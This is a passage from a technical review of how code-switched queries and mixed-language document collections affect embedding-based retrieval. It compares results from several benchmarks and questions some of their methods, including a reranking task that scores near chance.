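Comparing models within a column is much safer than comparing scores across columns, because every model in a column is tested on the same texts. LaBSE is far better than XLM-R at finding translations, and its score drops only slightly from monolingual to cross-lingual classification, which is good evidence that it can use English labels for other languages. The fall from 77.52 to 41.99 can't be attributed to language alone, because much else changes too. A controlled comparison would need the same comments in Malayalam, English and a mixture of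 the two.

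## Experiments that change only the language of the query

Search tests come closer to that ideal, because researchers can rewrite the queries and keep the same documents and relevance judgements. A difference in scores then can't be due to the topics, the number of relevant documents or the difficulty of the collection. For example, UTokyo-Yokoya-Lab's *webis touche2020 v3 CSR L* takes its documents and relevance judgements unchanged from an existing English dataset, and only its Chinese–English and Japanese–English queries are new.

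Rewriting a query can still change its meaning. One example from Zeng and colleagues turns "what is known about an mRNA vaccine for the SARS-CoV-2 virus?" into "mRNA vaccine for SARS-CoV-2 的已知信息和最新进展?". The Chinese words mean "known information and latest progress", so the new query adds a request for recent developments. Rewording a query may lower scores by a few points even within English, and none of the experiments below includes English paraphrases to measure this. The relevance judgements can also favour the original queries slightly. In large collections, assessors usually judge only the documents that earlier systems retrieved, and a mixed query gets no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody judged.

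### English queries rewritten by hand

Zeng and colleagues built the Code-Switching Retrieval benchmark-Lite (CSR-L) from four English datasets:

- Touché 2020 has 49 questions on controversial topics and about 304,000 documents containing arguments.
- TREC-COVID has 50 questions about the pandemic and about 171,000 biomedical papers.
- HumanEval has 158 descriptions of programming tasks and the 158 pieces of code that solve them.
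- FollowIR has about 200 queries with detailed instructions on what counts as relevant, and about 98,000 documents.

Three of the researchers, native speakers of Chinese who also work in English and Japanese, rewrote the queries. One person wrote each mixed query, and a second could edit or discard it. The rewriters had to use both languages for meaningful content, keep names and technical terms unchanged unless a standard translation existed, and limit changes in length to about 20%. In programming queries, they had to leave all code as it was.

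The table gives nDCG@10 for the original English queries and the Chinese–English versions. The last two columns are average changes, with and without FollowIR.

| Model | Type | Touché | HumanEval | TREC-COVID | All four | Without FollowIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 60.32 → 37.68 | 35.02 → 41.79 | 55.62 → 46.43 | −6.56 | −8.35 |
| e5-large-v2 | Embedding, English | 42.52 → 22.88 | 80.70 → 72.93 | 66.64 → 50.42 | −11.90 | −14.54 |
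| Multilingual E5-large | Embedding | 49.32 → 42.75 | 81.15 → 74.04 | 71.56 → 56.54 | −6.90 | −9.57 |
| BGE-M3 | Embedding | 55.02 → 50.00 | 61.33 → 59.26 | 54.70 → 52.32 | −2.38 | −3.16 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 75.77 → 68.55 | 99.22 → 98.90 | 94.68 → 89.72 | −3.68 | −4.17 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Cross-encoder | 40.91 → 32.01 | 85.53 → 84.62 | 84.58 → 69.88 | −6.67 | −8.17 |
| ColBERT v2 | Late interaction, English | 61.62 → 29.30 | 40.30 → 42.46 | 69.30 → 53.74 | −11.31 | −15.24 |

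The published averages understate the loss in ordinary search because they include FollowIR. Its score, p-MRR, measures whether documents move in the right direction when the instruction changes, not how good the ranking is. For example, a new version of the instruction might exclude documents that mention the year 1990. A score of 0 means no overall movement. Every model outside the Qwen3-Embedding family scores within five points of 0 in both conditions, so code-switching has little room to lower the score. Without FollowIR, the average loss for e5-large-v2 rises from 11.90 to 14.54 points.

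Touché and TREC-COVID account for most of the losses. Touché queries are short, and a language switch can replace the one word that names the topic. In "Should teachers get 终身教职?", where the Chinese means "tenure", BM25 can match only "should", "teachers" and "get". HumanEval descriptions are about four times as long, and a search engine has to pick one piece of code from only 158.

BM25 even gains 6.77 points on HumanEval with the Chinese queries. The rewriters had to keep code and function names, which help find the right solution. The Chinese phrases replaced some of the ordinary English, which might have matched any of the 158 solutions. But the rewriters followed the same rules in Japanese, where Zeng and colleagues found almost no change for BM25, from 35.02 to 34.75. The Chinese descriptions are also shorter, averaging 65 tokens against 88 for the Japanese, so the gain may have more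 to do with how the rewriters condensed the text than with Chinese.

The other Japanese results are similar to the Chinese ones, with average losses of 12.52 points for e5-large-v2, 3.86 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 8.12 for BM25. BGE-M3 loses noticeably more in Japanese than in Chinese (5.29 points compared with 2.38), mainly because it loses 9.29 on TREC-COVID. That dataset has about 50 queries, so one query falling from a perfect score to zero lowers the average by two points, and small differences between models mean little.

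Training on many languages helps more on some topics than on others. On Touché, multilingual E5-large loses 6.57 points, while the English e5-large-v2 loses 19.64. On TREC-COVID, the two models lose nearly the same amount, 15.02 and 16.22. BGE-M3 loses the least of the embedding models, but it isn't the best choice for mixed queries. On all three search datasets, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores higher on the mixed queries than BGE-M3 does on the original English ones.

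Zeng and colleagues conclude that no family of methods resists code-switching better than the others. CSR-L is a weak test of that claim. Its only late-interaction model, ColBERT v2, is an English model, so its large loss may come from its training data instead of its way of matching. The cross-encoders had to score every document in the collection instead of the usual short list. When the researchers let Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B select 100 candidates and Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B reorder them, the losses were about half those of the embedding model alone:

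| Pipeline | Touché | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B alone | 71.65 → 61.30 | 89.43 → 81.66 |
| The same, with Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 73.05 → 67.65 | 91.69 → 88.36 |

A cross-encoder can recover part of the loss when it reranks results, as it is usually used to do. Another reranker, jina-reranker-v3, also had smaller losses than the embedding model alone, but it lowered the scores on Touché for both kinds of query.

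All four datasets are in English, so every switch in CSR-L replaces English with a language that the documents don't use. Zeng and colleagues also ran a test with Chinese documents, using a language model to insert English into Chinese queries. Scores fell again, by 4.63 points for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, 7.39 for jina-embeddings-v3 and 7.88 for Arctic-Embed-l-v2.0, so mixed queries don't do worse only because they contain less English. This doesn't show that mixing itself is harmful, because the inserted words were again in a different language from the documents.

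### Eleven tasks rewritten by a language model

Rewriting by hand is slow, so Zeng and colleagues used a language model, MiMo-V2-Flash, to build a larger benchmark called CS-MTEB. It covers eleven tasks and nine languages mixed with English. They prompted the model to keep the text mainly in English and insert phrases in the other language where a bilingual person would. Two raters scored 50 of the queries, which averaged 9.16 out of 10 for naturalness and 9.78 for preserving the information.

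These are the scores for Chinese–English:

| Task type | What contains the switch | e5-large-v2 | Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (five datasets) | Query | 51.78 → 40.49 | 64.21 → 57.54 | 73.67 → 69.69 |
| Following instructions | Query and instruction | −0.99 → −4.97 | −3.20 → −4.32 | 5.10 → 4.07 |
| Clustering papers | 10% of the text | 62.00 → 55.71 | 60.09 → 54.09 | 68.21 → 61.70 |
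| Sentiment of tweets | Tweet | 73.97 → 57.47 | 64.78 → 56.94 | 72.07 → 68.50 |
| Sentence similarity | One sentence of each pair | 84.55 → 59.42 | 75.97 → 62.48 | 91.14 → 86.69 |
| Reranking | Query | 60.17 → 22.39 | 62.37 → 34.30 | 63.09 → 37.13 |
| Recognising paraphrases | One sentence of each pair | 59.88 → 54.42 | 58.09 → 56.29 | 75.55 → 72.90 |
| Average | | 55.91 → 40.70 | 54.62 → 45.33 | 64.12 → 57.24 |

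The paper's headline drop of up to 27% comes from e5-large-v2, an English model whose score falls from 55.91 to 40.70 on its worst language pair. The multilingual Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B loses 11% in Chinese.

The average gives each task type the same weight, so the single reranking dataset counts as much as the five retrieval datasets together. The reranking losses are also strangely large and hardly depend on the language. The three models lose between 24 and 38 points in Chinese, Japanese, German and Spanish. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B loses 26.0 points on reranking in Chinese and 26.9 in Spanish, but only about five points on sentence similarity in Spanish.

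### Reranking scores no better than chance

The reranking task uses questions from Ask Ubuntu, a help site for the Ubuntu operating system. According to the dataset's documentation page, MTEB's *AskUbuntuDupQuestions*, it has 361 queries, each with its own list of 20 candidate questions. On average, 5.47 of the 20 are similar to the query, and the model has to rank those above the rest.

Zeng and colleagues score this task with mean average precision (MAP), which is the mean of average precision over all queries. For one query, average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where relevant documents appear. If the only two relevant documents are at ranks 1 and 4, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

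With so many relevant candidates, even a random order scores fairly well. For N candidates of which R are relevant, the expected average precision of a random order is

E[AP] = (1/N) · [H + (R − 1)/(N − 1) · (N − H)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

For N = 20, H is about 3.60. With R = 5.47, randomly shuffling the candidates gives an expected score of 0.373, or 37.3 on the table's scale. The code-switched scores in the four languages range from 22.39 to 38.08. None is meaningfully better than chance, and e5-large-v2 scores 11 to 15 points below chance in every language.

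Code-switching is unlikely to make a model score much worse than chance, because the model would have to rank wrong candidates above right ones systematically, in four languages. The mixed queries are still mainly English, and the prompt kept product and software names unchanged, so even an English model should identify some of the right candidates.

A change in the candidate lists would explain the scores better. MTEB stores the lists of 20 separately from the queries and the 7,220 candidate questions. If the code-switched version lost those lists, the software may have ranked all 7,220 questions for every query. A random ranking would then score close to zero, scores between 22 and 38 would be respectable, and the drop would be similar whatever the second language. This is an inference from the scores, and nobody has confirmed it. Running the original English queries with the code-switched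 files would settle this. If those queries also scored far below 60, most of the drop would have nothing to do with language.

The results for the other five languages (Korean, French, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch) fit this explanation, although the table that reports them seems to have its columns in the wrong order. The "clustering" column gives e5-large-v2 scores of about 25 to 26, but in the first four languages the model scored between 54 and 60 on clustering and between 22 and 27 on reranking. If the column holds reranking scores, each model's reranking scores vary little across all nine languages: 22.4 to 26.4 for e5-large-v2, 34.3 to 38.1 for Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 and 35.3 to 37.3 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

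The published scores are detailed enough to recompute the averages without this task. Each cell shows the average loss in points, first with reranking and then without.

| Model | Chinese | Japanese | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 15.2 → 11.4 | 12.7 → 9.1 | 12.3 → 8.6 | 10.9 → 7.1 |
| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 | 9.3 → 6.2 | 8.0 → 5.1 | 6.6 → 3.6 | 5.6 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 6.9 → 3.7 | 7.1 → 4.0 | 7.3 → 4.0 | 6.6 → 3.2 |

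Excluding the doubtful reranking task reduces the largest drop from 27% to 21%. The correction matters more for the two multilingual models, because reranking accounted for between a third and more than half of their average loss. All the losses remain without it, so the general finding that code-switching lowers scores doesn't depend on that task.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring a precise order are the most fragile. They cite Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's fall from 63.09 to 37.33 in Japanese as evidence that matching meanings across languages is easier than judging relevance. This more specific claim does depend on the reranking results, and the pattern is less clear without them. In Chinese, e5-large-v2 loses 25 points on sentence similarity and 11 on retrieval, whereas the claim implies that retrieval should lose more.

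In a separate check, a language model inserted Chinese into the English queries of AILACaseDocs, a dataset of legal documents. Multilingual E5-large's score fell from 41.89 to 23.83, putting it below Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, whose score fell from 34.80 to 31.85.

### Queries written by bilingual speakers

CSR-L and CS-MTEB mostly start from an English sentence and measure how much performance drops when it is code-switched. For MiLQ, Kim and colleagues started from existing pairs of queries, one in English and one in the user's native language, and hired bilingual translators to write a mixed version of each pair. The translators used the native language as the matrix language and added English words where they considered them natural.

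The set covers eight native languages. Speakers of Swahili, Somali, Finnish, German and French each wrote versions of 151 queries for a collection of 113,000 English articles from the Los Angeles Times. Chinese, Persian and Russian have 44 to 47 queries each, and the documents are in the same language as the queries. The search engine receives each query's short title and longer description together.

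Other bilingual speakers rated the mixed titles 2.57 out of 3 on average for realism. The average was 2.95 for Somali and only 2.21 for German. The raters also voted for the version they would prefer to type. Where most of them agreed, mixed titles received an average of 1.43 votes out of a possible 3, compared with 0.87 for native titles and 0.89 for English ones. For German, mixed titles received only 0.46 votes and English ones 1.38. Somali speakers said in interviews that they often use English for modern concepts because Somali has few established terms for them, so a mixed query is a normal way for them to search. A German speaker might just type in English.

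Kim and colleagues tested BM25, the embedding model mContriever, and their own late-interaction models. They trained Mono-Distill on queries paired with documents in the same language, and Cross-Distill on queries paired with documents in a different language. The scores for English documents are MAP over the top 100 results, and those for native-language documents are nDCG@20, so scores are comparable only within each half of the table.

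| Documents | Query | BM25 | mContriever | Mono-Distill | Cross-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Native | 10.07 | 23.94 | 28.60 | 41.42 |
| English | Mixed | 36.29 | 31.05 | 45.89 | 51.44 |
| English | English | 48.71 | 34.88 | 57.93 | 51.48 |
| Chinese, Persian or Russian | Native | 32.19 | 28.34 | 47.92 | 48.44 |
| Chinese, Persian or Russian | Mixed | 11.94 | 21.75 | 44.94 | 46.30 |
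| Chinese, Persian or Russian | English | 2.31 | 20.73 | 43.16 | 49.40 |

For English documents, mixed-language queries score higher than native-language ones with all four methods. The gain is largest for BM25. In Swahili and Somali, BM25's average score rises from 12.35 to 38.35, and Mono-Distill's rises from 9.53 to 36.34. Once the query contains some English, then, word matching does slightly better than a neural model that was not trained to match across languages.

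Mixed queries usually score lower than English ones, but Cross-Distill's averages for the two are practically equal. In German, the mixed queries score 54.99 and the English ones 52.12. In French, the mixed queries score 55.59, the English ones 53.05, and the purely French ones 54.95. Training on French queries and English documents seems to have removed English's usual advantage. However, differences of two or three points on 151 queries could be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

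When the documents are in the native language, inserting English into the queries lowers every method's average score. BM25's drop in Chinese, from 25.72 to 3.67, is suspiciously large, since only about a tenth of the words in the mixed Chinese queries are English. Persian queries contain a similar amount of English, but BM25's score on them falls only from 34.29 to 26.02. The Chinese writers may have switched the most important words, as when "Bamiyan" replaces 巴米揚 in a query about the Buddha statues there. Or the software may split Chinese text into words differently when it contains English.

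### Averaging the vectors of two queries

People decide for themselves how much to mix, so MiLQ can't show what happens as the proportion changes. Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*, controlled the proportion by mixing vectors instead of words. They encoded two complete translations of the same query, e₁ and e₂, and took a weighted average:

e(λ) = [(1 − λ/100) · e₁ + (λ/100) · e₂] / ‖(1 − λ/100) · e₁ + (λ/100) · e₂‖

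Here λ is the percentage that comes from the second language. At 0 or 100 the result is one of the original queries, and at 50 both count equally. Dividing the vector by its length brings it back to length one. The search engine then uses e(λ) like any other query vector.

Averaging a query's English and Chinese embeddings can give better results than using either one alone. Suppose the relevant document is at (1, 0), and two irrelevant ones are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). An English query at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.80 to the relevant document and 0.96 to the first irrelevant one, so it ranks the wrong document first. A Chinese query at (0.8, −0.6) ranks the other irrelevant document first. Because the two errors are in opposite directions, they cancel in the average, which is (0.8, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to unit length. The averaged query has a similarity of 1 to the relevant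 document and 0.60 to each of the others, so it ranks the relevant document first.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with BGE-M3 on mMARCO, a search dataset with translations of the same queries and 8.8 million passages in 14 languages. For each of 35 language pairs, they searched passages in the first language, passages in the second, and both together, giving 105 settings with 1,484 queries each. In every setting they compared the best of five mixtures (λ = 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) with the better of the two single-language queries.

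| Collection | Settings | Mixture wins | Average gain in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without English passages | 79 | 79 | +0.95 |
| With English passages | 26 | 9 | −0.04 |
| All | 105 | 88 | +0.70 |

Most of the gains were small. The researchers' confidence intervals excluded zero in 66 of the 88 winning settings. The largest gain, 2.92 points, came from adding English to Arabic queries for Arabic passages. For each of the 13 other languages, English was the best language to mix in among those tested, and the best proportion was usually 50%. When neither language was English, a mixture that was 70% the passages' language usually worked best.

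Comparing the best of five mixtures with the better of only two queries favors the mixtures, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be high by luck. Zhu and colleagues checked this by choosing the proportion on one set of queries and testing it on another. The average gain over 273 settings was 0.72 points, and choosing with hindsight would have given 0.76, so luck explains very little of the result.

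Matching English words in the translated passages explains part of the gain in some languages, but not all of it. More than half of the Chinese passages contain Latin letters, mostly in names and abbreviations. For five languages with non-Latin scripts, the researchers kept only the passages and queries without Latin letters, and the average gain was 0.33 points. The gain from adding English to Arabic queries fell from 2.92 points to 1.13, while the gain for Japanese stayed at 1.13.

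The gains are larger where a model is weaker. On a smaller collection of 100,000 passages, adding an English translation to queries in Amharic, Khmer, Nepali, Sinhala and Swahili raised scores for passages in those languages by an average of 4.33 points. On the same collection, adding English to Arabic queries raised scores by 7.38 points with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 1.19 points with the 8B version. The larger model already ranks the Arabic passages well from the Arabic query, so the English translation helps less.

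### Why an averaged vector is not a code-switched query

A code-switched query normally expresses each idea once, in one language or the other, whereas an averaged vector contains the whole query in both. At λ = 50, the model encodes the Chinese and English versions as separate monolingual sentences, so it never has to process an English noun inside a Chinese clause. This method would also require the user to type the question in both languages or the search engine to translate it.

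Zhu and colleagues also tested mixed text, which gpt-5-mini wrote from the same pairs of queries. A single-language query beat every level of word mixing in all twelve settings (four language pairs with three collections each), while the averaged vectors usually did best at an intermediate proportion. At 50%, the averaged vectors scored an average of 6.09 points higher than the mixed text. Averaging gained much less over the better single-language query in the main experiment, 0.70 points, although that experiment used the full collection.

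The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the generated queries, some of which had lost part of their meaning. For example, a question about which foods are good for people with gout became "如果 you 有 gout?", which means only "if you have gout?". Such failures would lower the scores of the mixed text even if the model handled code-switching perfectly. It is unknown how much of the 6.09 points they explain.

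With both methods, scores fall for English passages and rise for Chinese ones as the share of Chinese grows. Zhu and colleagues use this agreement to justify averaging as a stand-in for mixed text. Averaging is reasonable for studying that trend, but not for deciding whether a bilingual person should mix languages in a search box, because the two methods give opposite results on whether a mixture can beat the better single-language query.

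### How the reference and the documents decide the result

The results seem to conflict only because their reference conditions differ. The first row covers only the embedding models that Zeng and colleagues tested in Chinese, not the cross-encoders or ColBERT.

| Experiment | Documents | Mixed query compared with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR-L, embedding models | English | English query | −2.4 to −12.4 |
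| Chinese test by Zeng and colleagues | Chinese | Chinese query | −4.6 to −7.9 |
| MiLQ, BM25 | English | Native query | +26.2 |
| MiLQ, BM25 | English | English query | −12.4 |
| MiLQ, BM25 | Native language | Native query | −20.3 |
| Averaged vectors | No English | Better of two queries | +0.95 |
| Averaged vectors | Some or all English | Better of two queries | −0.04 |

In the five rows with real mixed text, the score rises when the new words are in the language of the documents and falls otherwise. Kim and colleagues find that mixing helps, because they compare the mixed query with a native-language one, which has less English to match against English articles. Zeng and colleagues start from an English query and replace some of the English, so they find that mixing hurts. The same mixed query can score higher than the native-language query and lower than the English one, as in the invented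 currency example.

Averaging vectors is an exception to this rule because it adds a second language without removing any of the first. Two of the studies tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B by adding English to Chinese queries for Chinese documents. The model lost 4.63 points when Zeng and colleagues added English words to the text, but gained 2.62 when Zhu and colleagues added the vector of a full English translation. The studies used different collections, so the gap between the two results isn't exact.

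The language of the documents may not explain everything. If it did, a mixed query should score somewhere between the two single-language queries, as it generally does for English documents in MiLQ. For documents in Chinese, Persian and Russian, Kim and colleagues found a different pattern with Cross-Distill:

| Language | Native query | Mixed query | English query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 48.61 | 45.48 | 48.91 |
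| Persian | 47.26 | 45.39 | 47.99 |
| Russian | 49.46 | 48.02 | 51.30 |

This model does equally well or better with English queries, so replacing a few native words with English ones should not lower its scores. But in all three languages, the mixed queries score 1.4 to 3.4 points below both the fully native and the fully English queries. This is weak evidence, because there are fewer than 50 queries per language and the query writers may have lost some meaning when they combined the two versions. It is still the best evidence in these experiments that mixing itself lowers scores. CSR-L can't confirm this because Zeng and colleagues did not run fully Chinese or Japanese queries on the English documents, so we can't tell how much of e5-large-v2's 11.90-point loss comes from the mixing and how much from having fewer English words.

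## Searching collections that contain several languages

Most of those experiments searched documents in one language at a time, but law databases and company archives often contain several languages. An embedding model that is good at finding the right document in another language can still be bad at ranking documents in different languages against each other.

### Why a relevant passage can rank below irrelevant ones

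Suppose someone asks in English how much notice an employer must give before dismissing a worker, and the only passage with the answer is in Arabic. These similarities are invented:

| Passage | Language | Similarity | Rank among Arabic passages | Rank in the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | English | 0.80 | – | 1 |
| Overtime | English | 0.77 | – | 2 |
| Workplace safety | English | 0.74 | – | 3 |
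| Notice periods (the answer) | Arabic | 0.71 | 1 | 4 |
| Annual leave | Arabic | 0.62 | 2 | 5 |
| Court fees | Arabic | 0.48 | 3 | 6 |

The engine ranks the right passage first when it searches only the Arabic passages, but when it searches the whole collection, it ranks that passage fourth, behind three English passages that don't answer the question.

A simple way to describe this error is to split the score into two parts:

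sim(q, d) = m(q, d) + b(query language, document language)

Here m depends on the texts' meaning, and b depends only on their languages. In the example, b could be 0.20 for English passages and 0 for Arabic ones. Without b, the English passages would score 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54, and the Arabic answer would come first. A test on documents in a single language can't detect b, because b doesn't affect their order. Real models are less regular, but the formula helps in interpreting the results below.

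*LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) calls the two abilities weak and strong alignment. Under weak alignment, the Arabic passage closest to an English query is the most relevant Arabic passage. Strong alignment also requires relevant passages in any language to be closer to the query than irrelevant passages in the query's own language. *LAReQA* tests for strong alignment using XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions about 240 paragraphs, professionally translated into ten other languages. It pools the sentences of all eleven versions, so every question has eleven correct answers among about 13,000 sentences.

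They then trained several versions of multilingual BERT, an older language model. Two versions learned from the same 880,000 question-answer pairs, with the question and answer always in the same language. The version trained on batches that mixed pairs from different languages reached a MAP of 0.23, while the version trained on single-language batches reached 0.52.

The difference comes from the negatives, the 63 wrong answers from the same batch that the loss compared with each right answer. With eleven languages shuffled together, about 57 of the 63 are in a different language from the question, so a model can reject them by language alone. That would cut the loss from ln 64 (about 4.2) to about 1.9 without using the content at all. This shortcut doesn't work in single-language batches.

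A third version, trained on pairs in different languages, reached 0.66, but it was worse than some of the others at finding answers in the question's own language.

### English and Arabic documents in one index

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, using documents that an organisation might need to search. Their Legal collection contains 390 laws of the United Arab Emirates, and their Travel collection contains the foreign ministry's advice on visas and embassies. The source websites publish every document in English and Arabic. The researchers kept only one version of each, chosen at random, so no answer was available in both languages.

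A language model then wrote about 1,600 questions for Legal and 2,000 for Travel, each answerable from one document. Each question's language was also chosen at random, independently of the document's language. This makes the four combinations of question and document language comparable, since none should have systematically harder topics or longer documents.

The table shows Hits@20 as a percentage. The 95% confidence intervals are mostly between two and five points either side.

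| Question | Document | Legal, BGE-M3 | Legal, multilingual E5-large | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, multilingual E5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92 | 88 | 93 | 90 |
| Arabic | English | 89 | 51 | 91 | 55 |
| English | Arabic | 56 | 41 | 79 | 64 |
| English | English | 86 | 88 | 93 | 95 |
| Average, same language | | 89 | 88 | 93 | 92 |
| Average, different languages | | 72 | 46 | 85 | 59 |

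E5-large and BGE-M3 do equally well when question and document share a language. When the languages differ, E5-large loses 42 points on Legal and 33 on Travel, in both directions. BGE-M3 has trouble mainly when the question is in English and the document is in Arabic. It finds only 56% of the Arabic laws when given English questions, but with Arabic questions it finds English laws almost as often as Arabic ones.

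Amiraz and colleagues built their search engine for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the passages the engine finds. On Legal with BGE-M3, the answer was right for 68% of English questions about English documents and 30% of English questions about Arabic documents. When the search found no relevant passage, about 10% of answers were right, compared with 27% when the language model answered without any search. The prompt told the model to use only the passages it received, which probably explains some of that difference. The questions on which search fails may also be harder.

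### The language oracle and the balanced retriever

These losses could have two causes. An English question may be a poor match for the Arabic passage that answers it, or the match may be good but irrelevant English passages score higher. Amiraz and colleagues separated the two causes with what they call a language oracle, which limits the search to the language of the correct document. A real search engine couldn't do this because that language isn't known in advance.

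The oracle makes b in the formula the same for every remaining passage, and with it Hits@20 was nearly the same for all four language combinations. This result also bears on whether the relevance judgements, which came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were reliable. If Claude had been bad at recognising Arabic answers to English questions, the gap between language combinations would have remained.

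The oracle also removes about half the collection, which makes every search easier, and a correct result at rank 20 counts as much toward Hits@20 as one at rank 1. Smaller weaknesses in matching across languages could therefore still exist, but most of the loss must come from ranking the two languages against each other.

With BGE-M3, the error depends on the combination of query and document language, as b does in the formula. The engine computes each document's vector once and uses it for questions in both languages, yet Arabic questions can retrieve English documents, while English questions often can't retrieve Arabic ones. Amiraz and colleagues attribute the error to the document embeddings instead of the query embeddings, but these results don't support such a clean division.

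As a remedy, the researchers then tried a balanced retriever that needs no oracle or training. It takes the ten best Arabic passages and the ten best English ones, so it ranks each passage only against others in its own language. This raised overall Hits@20 by three to five points for BGE-M3 and by about 20 for E5-large, with no significant loss when the query and passage were in the same language.

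The method suits this collection unusually well because the documents are split evenly between two languages. With twelve languages, twenty places would leave fewer than two for each. If only 5% of a two-language collection were in Arabic, half the places would still go to Arabic passages. The method also produces two lists, so another step has to rank the passages together. Amiraz and colleagues use a cross-encoder to choose five of the twenty passages.

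### Max@R and the search for both versions

Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, designed a score for collections in which each answer exists in more than one language. For a query with a set R of correct passages,

Max@R = the rank of the lowest-placed passage in R

If the English version of the answer is at rank 1 and the Chinese version is at rank 40, Max@R is 40. The best possible value with two versions is 2. An ordinary score such as Hits@20 would count this query as a success because the English version is at rank 1.

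The usual cross-lingual tests, in which all the documents are in one language, gave little cause for concern. On XQuAD, jina-embeddings-v3 put the right passage first for 83.3% of English queries when the passages were Chinese, compared with 89.2% when they were English. Hong and colleagues then pooled the English and Chinese passages. These are the average Max@R values:

| Model | English queries | Chinese queries |
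|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-base | 53.0 | 651.0 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 13.2 | 17.7 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |

Only 0.5% of the Chinese queries, or about six of the 1,190, had both versions in the top ten, so the value of 651 is not due to a few queries with very poor results. After Hong and colleagues trained the model further on 2,800 examples, its Max@R for Chinese queries fell to 23.1.

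The ranks are somewhat inflated. XQuAD has 240 paragraphs per language, so a pool of two languages should contain 480 passages, too few for an average rank of 651. Hong and colleagues also publish a version of Max@R adjusted for pool size, which implies a pool of 2,380 passages, or one per question in each language. Each paragraph must therefore appear about five times. Rank 651 is 27% of the way down that list, which corresponds to roughly the 130th of 480 different passages, still far too low for a user to find. The repeats also help explain why even the best models have values around 10 instead of 2.

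BGE-M3 looks much better here than in the Arabic–English study. Its Max@R with English and Arabic passages is about 19 for queries in either language, with no sign of the one-sided failure seen on the Legal collection. Amiraz and colleagues argue that tests based on Wikipedia, the source of XQuAD's paragraphs, hide weaknesses because the models have trained on similar text. The Legal collection also has long documents on closely related subjects, so it may contain many more English passages that could outrank the right Arabic one.

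### Good cross-lingual scores with a strong language bias

A model with a strong language bias can still get good cross-lingual scores if the test counts results far enough down the ranking. *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compares five models on three mixed-language collections using Recall@100, the percentage of queries whose relevant document is among the top 100 results.

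| Model | CLIRMatrix | mMARCO | Large-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-text-v2 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 98.3 |
| Multilingual E5 | 48.3 | 77.5 | 93.8 |
| LaBSE | 21.4 | 65.2 | 93.5 |
| mmBERT | 6.0 | 12.1 | 30.3 |
| XLM-R | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Multilingual E5 comes second on all three. But Goworek and colleagues counted the languages of the retrieved documents and found that E5's results were skewed toward the query's language almost as strongly as those of BM25, which can hardly match documents in other languages. Nomic's results were spread almost evenly across languages. A skew like E5's need not lower Recall@100, because even if the first 30 results are irrelevant documents in the query's language, the right document can still appear among the other 70.

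The make-up of the collections may also explain why E5 does much better on Large-Scale than on CLIRMatrix. In Large-Scale, the queries are in English and nearly all the documents are in other languages, so a model that favors English has few English documents to wrongly rank first. CLIRMatrix has more than 1,000 documents in each of eight languages, and the correct document is never in the query's language. A model that favors the query's language could therefore rank over 1,000 wrong documents above the correct one. E5 scores 93.8 on Large-Scale and 48.3 on CLIRMatrix, while Nomic drops less, from 98.3 to 82.6. However, the collections also differ in their queries, which are whole sentences in Large-Scale and Wikipedia titles, such as "Finland", in CLIRMatrix.

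Translating all the documents into English should remove the competition between languages, as the oracle does. On mMARCO it raised E5's score from 77.5 to 94.7, although mMARCO's English passages are the originals from which the others were translated. On CLIRMatrix it lowered E5's score from 48.3 to 19.5. Goworek and colleagues describe the effect of translation as limited, which is true of Nomic but not of E5. The fall on CLIRMatrix has no obvious explanation, but it means ranking across languages can't be E5's only difficulty.

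Performance can be lower across languages than within one language even when no ranking is involved. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) asked six language models whether a fact-checked claim was relevant to a social media post. With English instructions, F1 averaged over the two labels was 67.2 when post and claim shared a language and 61.0 when they didn't. The models judged each pair separately, so no document in another language could outrank the claim. However, the two groups contain different posts and claims, which may account for some of the six-point gap.

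The "retrieval bias" in the title is a tendency to return the same few claims for many different posts, which is separate from language bias. When Vykopal and colleagues searched with multilingual E5, the most frequent top result was a fragment of JavaScript code, which ranked first 12 times. This tendency could distort measures of language bias that count results, because a few documents returned for many posts would raise the share of results in their language.

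### Towards English or towards the query's language

Researchers disagree about which language the models favour. Hong et al. conclude that most models rank irrelevant English documents above relevant ones in the query's language. Roy et al., Amiraz et al. and Goworek et al. mostly find that models prefer documents in the query's own language. English queries can't settle the question, because both preferences favour English documents.

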